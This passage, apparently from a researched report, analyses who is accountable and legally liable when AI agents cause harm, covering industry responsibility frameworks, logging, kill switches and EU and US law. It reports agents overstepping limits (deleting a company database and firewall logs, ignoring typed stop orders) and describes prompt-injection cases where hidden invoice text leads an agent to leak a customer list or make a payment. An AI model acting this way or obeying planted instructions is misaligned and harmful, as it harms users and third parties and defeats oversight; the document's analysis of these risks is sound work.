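A better reason to expect people to stay fairly careful is that a refund does not cover everything a victim loses. In the same survey, 85% of scam victims reported long-term effects, which can include distress and shame. A user whose agent leaks her private messages would have even more to fear, since money cannot make them private again. Under the theory, people take no care at all only when compensation is complete, so carelessness should be most likely with small purchases that a designer refunds without questions.

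### Whether designers would remove useful functions

Designers could respond to liability by making agents do less. Schäfer and Schönenberger note that large awards and high insurance premiums in American product liability led many manufacturers to leave the market. A designer who had to pay for every mistaken purchase might similarly stop its agent from buying things.

Sometimes a company should drop a function. Suppose a function is worth $100 to the company that offers it, proper precautions cost $80, and the function still causes $30 of harm to other people. If the company only has to take the precautions, it keeps the function and gains $20, even though society as a whole loses $10. If the company also has to pay for the harm, it drops the function.

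Designers who are held responsible for harm might remove useful functions. If users value automatic payments at $50 a year each and the expected harm is $10, the designer can keep the function and raise the price to cover the harm, and most users will still want to pay. But someone who gives an agent away as free software, as Peter Steinberger did with OpenClaw, has no price to raise, gains almost nothing from users' benefits, and could lose a great deal from their accidents.

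Frontier Economics found that British payment firms added more checks and delays, mainly on riskier payments, such as those going abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, and for customers they considered vulnerable. But people made more payments overall than before, and the Payment Systems Regulator found no evidence that any firm had left the market because of the rule. Few banks could survive without offering payments, however, so they had strong reasons to stay. A designer could remove one function from an agent much more easily than a bank could leave the payments market.

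Refunds also come too late for some kinds of harm. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability after the event is not enough for the most advanced AI, and that government bodies or neutral experts should check developers' safety work beforehand.

A designer could instead keep a risky function and let the user take on the risk. For example, an agent might refuse purchases above $200 unless its user raises the limit. If she raises it, she would pay for any mistaken purchases above $200 herself. This is fair if she understood the choice when she made it and only her own money is at risk.

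## Naming one accountable party

Somebody has to answer for an agent's mistake, regardless of who pays for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens gives a widely used definition of accountability. A person or organisation is accountable if it must explain its conduct to someone who can question and judge it, and if it may face consequences.

The person accountable for a task need not do the work, just as a finance director answers for accounts that clerks prepare. An agent cannot be accountable. The one that deleted PocketOS's database produced a confession afterwards, but it had nothing to lose and could not compensate anyone.

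Organisations that write rules for agents try to settle who is accountable before anything goes wrong. They have mostly borrowed their method from cloud computing.

### The model from cloud computing

Under its shared responsibility model, Amazon tells cloud customers that it is responsible for security "of" the cloud, such as locking its buildings, and they are responsible for security "in" the cloud, such as choosing their passwords. Other providers have similar models, which divide the work this way because each party controls things the other cannot.

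How a cloud provider and its customer divide security work depends on the service. A customer who rents bare machines (infrastructure as a service) secures the operating system, the programs and the data. With a platform for building programs (platform as a service), the provider also looks after the operating system. With finished software such as webmail (software as a service), the provider runs nearly everything, and the customer secures only its data, user accounts and settings.

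A clear division of responsibility is not always the best one. In 2019, an intruder got past a misconfigured firewall at the American bank Capital One, obtained credentials from Amazon's cloud, and copied data on about 106 million people. The bank was responsible for the firewall, and a US regulator fined the bank $80 million. Later that year, Amazon introduced a version of its credential service that is much harder to attack in this way. Amazon could have made its customers' mistakes less dangerous earlier, but the division of responsibility did not require it to.

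Responsibility for security is harder to divide for agents than for rented computers. One company may train the model, another build the product and a third supply the tools, while the agent chooses actions that none of them specified.

### Four schemes for agents

Industry groups and companies published several schemes for assigning responsibility for agents in 2026. The most detailed is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The framework divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model. Each layer contains several activities, such as training users or securing connections to other software, and there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity". Other parties may do some of the work. For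 example, the application's developer is accountable for an agent's connections to outside data, though the customer does part of the work.

Anthropic divides an agent into four components: the model, the "harness" of instructions and limits around it, the tools it can use, and the environment it runs in. A well-trained model can still do harm through a tool with too much access, so each component needs safeguards. Anthropic explains where safeguards could go, but it does not name an accountable party for any component or say who is responsible if a safeguard is missing.

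The Frontier Model Forum lists five groups instead: model developers, deployers, providers of tools and harnesses, third parties such as the shops an agent visits, and users. It wants guidance for each group to match the parts that group controls. Deployers, for example, should use sandboxes, restrict access and watch for unusual behaviour. In its entry for tool providers, the Forum describes what they supply but assigns them no duty.

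The last scheme, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026), builds on an earlier list of 247 security objectives, which the Alliance had divided among five roles in the supply chain. It adds an "Agent Owner" who is accountable for everything the agent does and cannot pass this accountability to anyone else.

| Scheme | Who answers | What it leaves to the end user |
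|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | One party for each activity | Follow use policies, report anomalies, limit the data entered |
| Anthropic | Not assigned | Choose tools, data, permissions and environments with care |
| Frontier Model Forum | Each group, for what it controls | Decide what to use the agent for; grant and withdraw permissions |
| Cloud Security Alliance | The agent's owner, for all its actions | No separate role; the nearest is "AI customer" |

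The user's role varies widely. In CoSAI's scheme, users mostly follow rules set by others. The Forum and Anthropic leave users with decisions that largely determine how much harm an agent can do. The Forum notes that the potential damage grows with the permissions a user has granted, and it wants the industry to help users understand the risks.

Most of the organisations behind these schemes sell models, platforms or agents, or represent companies that do, so they benefit from each duty that falls on a customer. CoSAI does make suppliers accountable for most of the technical work, so the schemes are not simply self-serving, but some of those duties are lighter than they look. For example, the model provider is accountable for how easily planted instructions fool its model and for documenting the model's known weaknesses. Nobody yet knows how to make a model fully resistant to planted instructions,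 so a provider may be able to meet much of this duty by publishing a description of the weakness.

CoSAI also doesn't distinguish consistently between administrators and users. Its role descriptions separate the people who use AI from the people who govern it, but its tables of duties combine them in a single column, "End User/Organization". Whoever falls under that column is accountable for access management, use policies and detecting unapproved AI. An employer can reasonably answer for these things, but an office worker cannot. The column makes little sense for a person using AI at home, because she would be accountable for training herself.

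### What governments ask of users

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, makes end-user responsibility one of its four main dimensions. Despite the name, most of the work in this dimension falls on the organisation that deploys the agent, which should tell people what the agent can do and train the employees who work with it. Another dimension is keeping humans meaningfully accountable.

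Britain's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (2025) lists end users as a group, but addresses its requirements to developers, system operators and data custodians. Operators have to give users guidance on using and configuring the system, and explain how it will use their data.

These two texts are closer to CoSAI's view of the user than to Anthropic's or the Forum's. In both, the user's role is to be informed and use the agent as intended, not to design its security. The untraceable payment in the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies shows what can happen when nobody can trace a failure to one party.

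### Tracing a leak through the layers

CoSAI illustrates its method with the example of a customer service chatbot. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past the chatbot's safeguards, and the chatbot then reveals personal data from a connected database. CoSAI expects that, without a scheme for assigning responsibility, the model provider would blame the configuration, the cloud provider would blame its customer, and the application team would blame the model.

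Under the scheme, each party is responsible for a different failure. The model provider is responsible for the model's weakness, and the cloud provider for the isolation between its customers, which limits how far an attack can spread. The application's developer is responsible for the lack of controls to keep the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach, and responding to the leak.

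The same method applies to the office worker's agent, which sent the customer list to a stranger because of a line hidden in an invoice. This example assumes her employer bought the agent as a finished product.

| Layer | Accountable party | What it has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model provider | Why the model obeyed text in an invoice, and whether customers knew that it might |
| Platform | Cloud provider | Whether the attack could have reached other customers |
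| Application | Designer | Why nothing checked a message that carried the customer list to an unknown address |
| Information | Employer | Why the list was unlabelled and in a drive that the agent could open |
| Business and usage | Employer | Why the agent could write to any outside address, and how fast the company told its customers |

The worker has little to explain because she followed the company's policy. Her remaining duty is to report the leak when she notices it. The administrator probably made the decisions in the last two rows, but the company owes the customers an explanation because they gave their details to the company.

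Who is accountable depends on the cause. If the list went to the wrong person because she typed "Chris" without saying which one, the customer is accountable, because CoSAI assigns everything users type to the customer, whichever kind of service it buys. The designer of a finished product is accountable for documents the agent retrieves, such as the invoice. If the employer had built its own agent on a rented platform, accountability for those documents would be "shared".

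Accountability also changes with the agent's independence, which CoSAI ranks from level 0 to level 5. At levels 0 and 1, where a person starts every action, the user or her organisation is accountable for what the agent does. At levels 2 and 3, where a person approves the agent's plans or supervises it, accountability moves to the application's developer. At levels 4 and 5, where people deal only with exceptions or review the results afterwards, the developer shares accountability with the provider of the agent platform.

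This principle is sensible because a person who starts each action has more control over it. But the levels are hard to apply. The worker's agent is at level 3 if she watches it work and at level 4 if she is in a meeting, so its level may change during the day. The organisation that deploys an agent also chooses its level, so it has some reason to pick one that makes a supplier accountable. A supplier would want its contract to specify a lower level.

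### Whether sharing becomes deflection

Critics of shared responsibility argue that it gives powerful companies a polite way to pass on their duties. PointGuard AI's *Debating AI Security Shared Responsibility While the House is On Fire* calls this "responsibility deflection". It argues that a supplier that relies on customers to check an agent's actions is making them compensate for unsafe defaults. Its example is the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic created for connecting models to tools. When researchers reported structural weaknesses in the protocol, Anthropic first responded by stressing that developers were responsible for implementing it securely. PointGuard sells AI security products, so it has a commercial reason to call existing safeguards inadequate, but the experiments on approval prompts support its main point.

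A related worry is that when everyone shares the responsibility, nobody really has it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "accountability sink", an idea borrowed from the writer Dan Davies.

CoSAI's rule addresses a common way of deflecting blame. The customer list leaked only because several safeguards failed together, so each party can truthfully say that another could have stopped the leak. Under the rule, the designer must still explain why its product lacked a check, and the employer must still explain its mail settings.

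But CoSAI breaks the rule of one accountable party at the two highest levels of agent independence, where it shares accountability. The rule matters most there because those agents' behaviour is hardest to trace to a single party. CoSAI's list of the evidence each layer should produce also names two accountable parties for the information, application and platform layers. The two may cover different activities within a layer, but the list does not separate those activities.

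Some failures also arise from how security activities interact. The virtual machine around Claude Cowork, for example, isolated the agent well but shut out companies' monitoring software. Isolation and monitoring can each have a competent owner while nobody is accountable for checking that they work together.

The larger gap is that nobody answers for the incident as a whole. A customer whose details have leaked does not want partial explanations from five companies, most of which she has never heard of. The Cloud Security Alliance's agent owner would fill this gap. The worker's employer should be the owner of her agent, because it chose to deploy the agent and collected the customers' details. The employer would answer to the customers, and the parties in the table would answer to the employer. Vercel did something similar when it answered to its customers for a break-in that had probably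 begun at Context AI.

This works because a party can answer for an incident without being to blame for it. An employer that could not have prevented a leak can still explain it, repair what damage it can and press its suppliers for changes. The idea suits home users less well. A person whose household agent sends a friend's address to a stranger can reasonably warn the friend, but she cannot explain why the model followed a hidden instruction or make the designer tell her. For consumer products, the designer should answer for the agent's behaviour, and the user for the access and instructions she knowingly gave it.

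Naming a party also achieves little if the party faces no consequences for failing. CoSAI leaves consequences to law, contracts and internal policy, and advises organisations to cover remedies in their contracts with suppliers. A large bank can do that, but a small firm usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms. By Bovens' definition, a named party that faces no consequences is not fully accountable.

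### What an accountable party needs

An accountable party needs the power to change or stop the agent, and enough evidence to find out what it did.

#### A named owner

A company can answer to its customers as a whole, but inside the company a named person needs to be responsible for an agent's security. According to NHI Mgmt Group's *MIT's AI risk study exposes the developer accountability gap*, an organisation should be able to list all its agents, explain what each is for, say who owns it, and prove that its permissions are narrow. The group, which sells training in this field, advises companies to assign ownership of an agent to the team that can actually restrict it while it runs, even if the organisation chart places ownership elsewhere.

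Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal said at a conference for US government officials on 21 October 2026 that the employees responsible for an agent also need a "kill switch" (MeriTalk, 2026). CoSAI requires that a person be able to intervene immediately in any autonomous agent. For the most independent agents, it asks organisations to test the switch every month or after each new deployment. The switch has to work outside the model, unlike the typed orders that failed to stop Summer Yue's agent.

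A kill switch limits harm that builds up over time, but it cannot undo a single fast action. CoSAI's suggested response time for a safety violation is about ten seconds, and by then the customer list would already have leaked.

#### A separate identity

Many agents run under the login of the employee who uses them. This is easy to set up, but it gives the agent all the employee's rights and records the agent's actions under the employee's name. NIST warned about shared credentials in August 2026.

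An agent with its own identity can have narrower rights than the person it works for. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told the October conference, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles." An administrator can also suspend a misbehaving agent without locking the employee out of her work.

An agent with its own identity can still be unsafe because it may have rights that its user lacks, as the software-update agent that deleted the firewall logs did. The records therefore need to name both the agent and the person it acted for. The software should also check the rights of both, so that an employee cannot use an agent to do something he is not allowed to do himself.

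#### Logs that separate requests from choices

According to CoSAI, an agent's log should contain the agent's identity and session, each tool call with its inputs, the model's reasoning if available, messages between agents, human interventions, and attempts to cross a boundary. To assign accountability, an investigator also needs the user's exact request and the rule that allowed each action. For the worker's agent, a useful log might contain these records.

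| Acting party | Action | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Asks for this month's invoices to be filed | – |
| Agent, for the worker | Opens an invoice from an unknown sender | The worker's request |
| Agent, for the worker | Opens the customer list | Text in the invoice; no request for the list |
| Agent, for the worker | Sends the list to an outside address | Text in the invoice; the administrator's rule allows any address |

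If the agent had used her login, the last two records would look as if she had stolen the list. With separate identities, anyone reading the log can see that she didn't, and can trace the theft to the invoice, the missing check and the administrator's rule.

The last column is the hardest to fill in. Software can record the text the model received, but the model takes in requests and documents as one stream, so an investigator can't prove from a log which sentence led to an action and has to infer it from the order of events. The model's written reasoning may help, but it doesn't always accurately describe what produced the action.

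Detailed logs also reduce users' privacy, since a log of everything an agent reads for the worker includes her correspondence. CoSAI notes that such logs may count as records under data protection rules, and it makes the organisation's governance staff responsible for deciding how long to keep them. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring that respects privacy among the unsolved research problems.

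### Whether a person must stay involved

Officials at the October conference disagreed about how closely people should supervise agents. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, said that a human always has to be "in the loop", and that his agency was taking this approach. Rojas doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cuts and limited support from contractors. He preferred to restrict the tools' privileges, monitor them continuously, and let them do the work and report back.

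The two positions may be closer than they sound. According to MeriTalk, Phogat stressed human oversight while an AI system pursues its assigned goals, which need not mean approving every action. If he did mean approving every action, Rojas has the stronger argument, because busy government employees are unlikely to review actions better than Anthropic's paid testers did. The Forum worries that approvals users click through without reading create an "illusion of oversight".

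A person in the loop can also become a convenient person to blame for the failures of a system over which she had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. For example, an agency that makes a clerk approve 300 actions a day can blame the clerk for an accident she could not have prevented. By the ability condition, the person who designed that arrangement bears more responsibility than the clerk.

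Phogat's view is stronger for actions that are both serious and irreversible, such as releasing law enforcement records. These are less common, so a person can give each one proper attention. For other actions, an owner can be accountable without approving anything in advance, as long as she sets the limits, reads the reports and can stop the agent.

### What AI experts think

The survey by Saeri and colleagues is the largest recent attempt to find out whom experts hold responsible. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 risks from AI, including security weaknesses in AI systems. For each risk they knew about, they rated the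 responsibility of seven types of actor from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible").

Developers of general-purpose AI (the model providers in the worker's case) received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. So did governments, regulators and standards bodies in most areas. People affected by AI who do not necessarily use it generally received 2 or 3. The researchers call users' responsibility moderate at most in their results section, but moderate to high for many risks in their discussion section.

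NHI Mgmt Group reports that the panel held developers primarily responsible for the security of AI systems, with full consensus, and rated users far lower. This account is third-hand, but one of the experts also called it "the consensus view" that model developers are primarily responsible, and disagreed with it. That expert thought the weakness usually lies in the whole system rather than the model, so whoever deploys the system should manage it. An expert on privacy risks argued similarly that the deployer chooses the suppliers, decides what the system records and who has access, and deals directly with the people whose data is at stake.

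These objections are stronger for agents than for chatbots, because the survey covered AI in general and an agent's deployer controls much more of what can go wrong. The model provider could have made the worker's agent less likely to follow the instructions in the invoice, but only the employer could have moved the customer list to another drive.

The study also defined "consensus" loosely, as at least 90% of the ratings falling within one point of the median, so an expert who answered "highly responsible" counted as agreeing with a median of "primarily responsible". Experts could give a 5 to several types of actor, so the study does not identify one accountable party. And each rating combined three questions that can have different answers: who ought to act, who is able to, and whose conduct contributes to the harm.

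The finding about users is firmer because it fits the other evidence. Experts rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, yet gave them much less responsibility than developers. Saeri and colleagues point out that this is normal in other dangerous industries. Passengers suffer most when an aircraft fails, but engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for its safety. Aviation has mandatory standards, inspectors and liability to enforce this responsibility, while the researchers found that comparable mechanisms for AI were only beginning to appear or did not exist.

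## Who is liable in law when an agent causes harm

The party named as accountable for an agent is not necessarily the one that must pay when it causes harm, and several laws can make the agent's designers liable. Security vendors commonly say that the organisation that switched the agent on must pay. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Help Net Security that courts and regulators have been consistent about this, so "the vendor is never the answer". His rule is roughly right about what an organisation owes its own customers, but it is wrong about designers and leaves out people who use agents at home.

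Liability depends largely on who is suing whom. If the office worker's agent leaks the customer list, the customers may seek compensation from her employer, and the employer may then try to recover the money from the designer. The employer and the designer can both be liable for the same leak.

### Companies that blame their software

The best-known decision in this area concerns the chatbot on Air Canada's website. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but another page of the website said that the airline did not accept applications after the journey.

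In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to check one page against another. He ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

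The Air Canada decision seems right, but it is a weak precedent for agents. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind the courts. Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) suggests that the airline might have defended itself by showing how it had trained and tested the chatbot. He also mentions a report that the chatbot did not use AI. But the principle is much older than this case. In 1972, an American appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy that its computer had renewed.

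The tribunal also did not consider whether a supplier should share the loss, because Moffatt had claimed only against the airline. An American court has considered a supplier's liability in a case brought by Derek Mobley, who alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied for jobs with the company's customers. In July 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be directly liable under discrimination law as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. The ruling only let the case continue, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that suppliers are never liable.

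California has since addressed Air Canada's argument by statute. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, known as AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) gives no example of anyone winning with this defence.

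Under AB 316, a claimant still has to prove her case, for example by showing that the defendant's carelessness caused the harm. Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was partly to blame. Business groups had feared losing these arguments, but the final text keeps them available.

The statute also treats developers and users alike. The office worker's employer could not defend itself in a Californian court by saying that the agent acted on its own. But it could argue that the designer had failed to build a check on outgoing mail, and the designer could reply that the employer had let the agent open the customer folder. The court would then divide the blame between them, instead of applying a rule that the deploying organisation is always responsible for the result.

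### Europe's new rule for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products is the clearest exception to the vendors' claim. It makes a manufacturer liable for the damage a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It counts software as a product, including software used over the internet, so the designer of an agent is a manufacturer. If a defective model made the agent defective, the model provider can also be liable, and the victim can claim the full amount from either company.

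The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The directive originally said "after 9 December", but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a correction moved the start one day earlier. Older products stay under a 1985 directive. Each EU country must also write the new rules into its own law. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted only three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and found no public progress in five others, including Spain and Greece. If a country is late, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

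A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Warnings cannot make up for a defect, so Anthropic's advice to watch Cowork for suspicious actions would not be a defence by itself. An attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the attacker exploited a weakness that made the product defective. If a product can develop unexpected behaviour, its manufacturer remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

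A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was careless, for example if she neglected to install a security update. But manufacturers also have to allow for foreseeable misuse, and the directive's example is a machine operator who loses concentration. A home user who approves a harmful request after fifty harmless ones looks a lot like that operator. The designer would argue that she was negligent because she could have refused, but the experiments on approval prompts would help her case.

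She would also get help proving her claim. If the designer withholds relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the agent was defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect was likely and does not have to explain how the model works internally.

#### Losses the directive does not cover

The directive's main weakness is that it covers few kinds of loss. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and destruction or corruption of data not used for work. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy do not qualify on their own.

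Few of the best-known agent accidents would therefore give rise to a claim, even if they had happened in Europe under the new rules. PocketOS is a company, and its agent deleted business data. The buyer who came for Matt Robb's keyboard lost only time and travel costs. A leaked customer list is a breach of privacy. By contrast, a person whose agent corrupted the only copy of her family photographs could claim under the directive for the cost of restoring them.

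It also excludes free, open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. Someone who loses her photographs because of such an agent may have nobody to claim compensation from. A company that builds the same software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

### Duties that apply before any harm

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation from 2024, requires manufacturers to sell software and connected devices with a "secure by default" configuration, fix vulnerabilities and supply security updates. These duties start on 11 December 2027, though since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The act covers an agent that people install, along with the online processing it depends on, but generally not one that exists only as a website. A manufacturer can agree on different settings with a business that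 orders a tailor-made product, but not with consumers.

This fits the layered position well, but the act does not define a secure default for agents. Anthropic could argue that auto mode qualifies because it did better than human testers, and a critic could reply that it still missed some dangerous commands. Whether a default counts as secure could also affect compensation, because under the product liability directive a court must presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered.

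The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit. The provider, usually the designer, must manage the system's risks, build in logging, protect it against attack and make it possible for people to oversee it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, give competent people the authority to oversee the system, monitor its performance and keep its logs for at least six months.

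None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms that lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as toys and lifts. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Providers and deployers must still take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

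Filing invoices is not a high-risk use, so most of these duties would not apply to the office worker's employer even in 2028. If the employer used the same agent to rank job applicants, it could take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's, because it would have turned a general tool into a high-risk one. In that case, the vendors' claim is close to the truth. A person who uses an agent only for private purposes does not count as a deployer.

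Regulators enforce both acts mainly with fines, which do not go to victims. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### When an agent spends the user's money

American payment law treats an AI agent much like a relative who has borrowed a bank card. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from household accounts, limits what a customer can lose through an unauthorised transfer. But *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), excludes from that protection transfers by anyone to whom the customer gave her card or codes. If that person exceeds the authority she gave, the customer is "fully liable" until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, applies the same rule to AI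 agents. A user who withdraws an agent's access in an app should therefore also tell her bank.

Some lawyers are less sure. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks could have to pay for agents' mistakes, because the regulation also lets customers dispute an "incorrect" transfer. Goodwin's reading seems stronger if the bank paid exactly what the agent requested, since the mistake was then in the request, not the transfer. The CBA, a trade association for consumer banks, says it is uncertain how these rules apply to agents.

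The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that a transfer is unauthorised if a hacker makes it using account details stolen from a company the customer gave them to. The FAQs do not mention AI agents, but a transfer made with card details stolen from an agent's designer appears to qualify.

Neither rule clearly covers a planted instruction. Suppose a hidden line in an invoice makes a home user's agent pay $900 to a criminal. The criminal never obtained her account details, and the agent had permission to make payments. The bank would argue that she bears the loss because her agent exceeded its authority, while she would argue that the bank does because a fraudster initiated the payment. Both arguments are reasonable, and the regulation's text does not settle which is right.

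Liability also depends on the payment method. A credit card customer can dispute charges for goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and Goodwin notes that the seller usually bears the loss in practice. Business accounts get less protection. If a company and its bank agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the company is generally bound by the payment even if nobody authorised it.

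#### The user against the designer

Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight within all the user's stated limits but leaves her one hour to clear customs and check her bags in again. She could argue that any traveller would expect a usable ticket, and the company that runs the agent could argue that it did what she asked. No statute settles whether she can recover her money from the company, so a court would have to examine her instructions, how the agent interpreted them and the records.

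Standing rules therefore have legal value as well as a security function. If a user sets a $200 limit and the agent spends $900, she has a good argument that the company broke its agreement. Her argument is much weaker if she only typed "find me a good deal". Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to verify the user's instruction, enforce her limits and keep records of each transaction. A company that complies can probably avoid fines from Visa, but its customers can still sue it.

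### How far terms of service can shift the loss

Designers' terms put much of the responsibility on users. Anthropic's help page on using Cowork safely says users remain responsible for what Claude does on their behalf, including the messages it sends and the purchases it makes. The OpenAI terms that took effect for American consumers in December 2024 required users to check the accuracy of the output. They also capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months.

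Such terms are hardest to enforce against European consumers. Under the EU product liability directive, a manufacturer cannot limit its liability to an injured person by contract. For other kinds of loss, under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against her. A term that made a home user pay for every mistake of an agent she could not inspect might well be unenforceable under this rule, although a court would have to consider the contract as a whole.

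American consumers have narrower protection. The statute behind Regulation E voids any agreement, with any party, that waives a consumer's rights under it, so a designer's terms cannot take away her right to a refund from her bank after a theft. But the statute gives her no rights against the designer when an agent makes a bad purchase. US courts often enforce liability caps in consumer contracts unless the terms are grossly unfair or the company's conduct was worse than ordinary carelessness.

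The terms mostly hold against businesses. Business contracts often cap a supplier's liability at about a year's fees. If the worker's employer pays $50,000 a year for its agents and a leak costs it $2 million, such a cap would leave it with at least $1.95 million of the loss. English courts can strike down an unreasonable cap in standard terms, but they are reluctant to do so for a large company that could have negotiated. The best support for the vendors' claim is that the deploying organisation often does bear the loss, though only because of the contract it signed.

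Contract terms bind only the people who agree to them. The customers on the leaked list never accepted the designer's terms, so a liability cap in those terms does not limit their claims.

### The office worker at work and at home

At work, the office worker usually has the least to pay. Employers are generally liable to outsiders for what employees do in the course of their jobs. California also requires employers to reimburse employees for losses they incur as a direct result of their duties. The worker might still lose her job, and her defence would be weaker if she had deliberately broken a rule.

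The most important European law for the customer list is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It requires her employer to protect the customers' details because the employer decides how to use them. Customers can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss, and the employer avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. In December 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's highest court ruled that an attacker's involvement does not prove this by itself. The designer may also owe the customers compensation if it handled their data for the employer and broke its own duties under the GDPR.

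Someone who uses an agent at home has no employer to bear the loss, but she has some consumer-law protections that companies lack. The GDPR also does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so if her agent leaks a friend's address, the friend could not normally use the GDPR against her.

| What the agent does | At work | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an unwanted payment from a US bank account | The employer usually bears the loss | She usually bears it, unless the payee or designer repays her |
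| Exposes US account details to a thief, who uses them | The employer may still bear the loss | The bank bears most of it if she reports the theft promptly |
| Deletes the only copy of some files in the EU | The product liability directive gives no claim | She can claim from the designer if the agent was defective |
| Sends people's addresses to a stranger in the EU | Customers can claim from the employer, and sometimes from the designer | The GDPR normally gives no claim against her; the designer's position is less clear |

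The loss from the same fault in the same agent can therefore fall on any of four parties. "Whoever switched it on" is a fair guess for the work column but is wrong for two rows of the home column, where the bank or the designer may have to pay.

### Questions the courts have yet to decide

No court has applied the new product liability rules, since they cover only products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Judges will have to decide how much resistance to planted instructions the public is entitled to expect. A designer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but that defence is unlikely to work for a weakness that researchers have discussed for years. The designer would do better to argue that no agent resists every attack, so nobody is entitled to expect one that does. A victim could reply that, in that case, the designer should have limited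 what the agent could do.

Designers also change agents constantly. Under the directive, an update that substantially modifies a product counts as placing a new product on the market. A court may have to decide whether an agent on sale before 9 December comes under the new rules when its model is replaced.

In the US, it is not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death, but the parties settled in January 2026 before any final ruling. Goodwin's June 2026 analysis treats disputes between users and agent payment companies as unresolved. That month in Congress, Representative Bill Foster doubted that there was enough legal certainty about what happens when an agent's payment goes wrong, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions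 around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

Legislation may answer some questions about liability before the courts do. Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling payment disputes, reports that a proposed EU Digital Fairness Act of 11 November 2026 covers consumer contracts that AI agents make. It would require control settings for consumers and disclosure of conflicts of interest. American case law may develop more slowly, because OpenAI's consumer terms send most US disputes to private arbitration, which creates no precedent, and few people will hire a lawyer to dispute a $90 payment.
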